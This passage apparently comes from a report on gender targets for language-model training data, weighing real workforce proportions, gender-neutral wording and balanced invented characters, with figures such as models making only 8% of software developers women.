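Workforce shares suit requests about the real world. Someone generating fictional patients or employees to test a computer system needs realistic proportions, and Jiang and colleagues note that accurate statistics can be essential in medicine. Using this target would also raise the share of women in responses about some jobs. Without further training, the models in their study made only 8% of software developers women, compared with 21% in the real workforce. But they warn that copying real proportions can reinforce existing inequality. The target would also need regular updates as the workforce changes.

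Leaving gender out avoids having to choose one. This works best when gender is irrelevant to the request, as in instructions for an engineer's safety report. About 61% of the human replies in LIGHT's test conversations contained no gendered words, so neutral text can be natural. Leaving gender out is harder in long fiction, because readers expect to know who the characters are. Neutrality can also be uneven. In the animal stories, most models usually avoided gender, but nearly all the animals they did give a gender were male. Writers also have fewer neutral options in languages such as Spanish, which mark gender on many nouns and adjectives.

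Developers can pursue all three targets in a single corpus by applying them to different kinds of text. They could balance the genders of invented people, keep real proportions in text about the labor market, and remove needless pronouns from instructions. They would leave text about health, history and named people unchanged, except to correct errors. Sorting the corpus this way would take more work than running a word list over it, and none of these experiments tested it.
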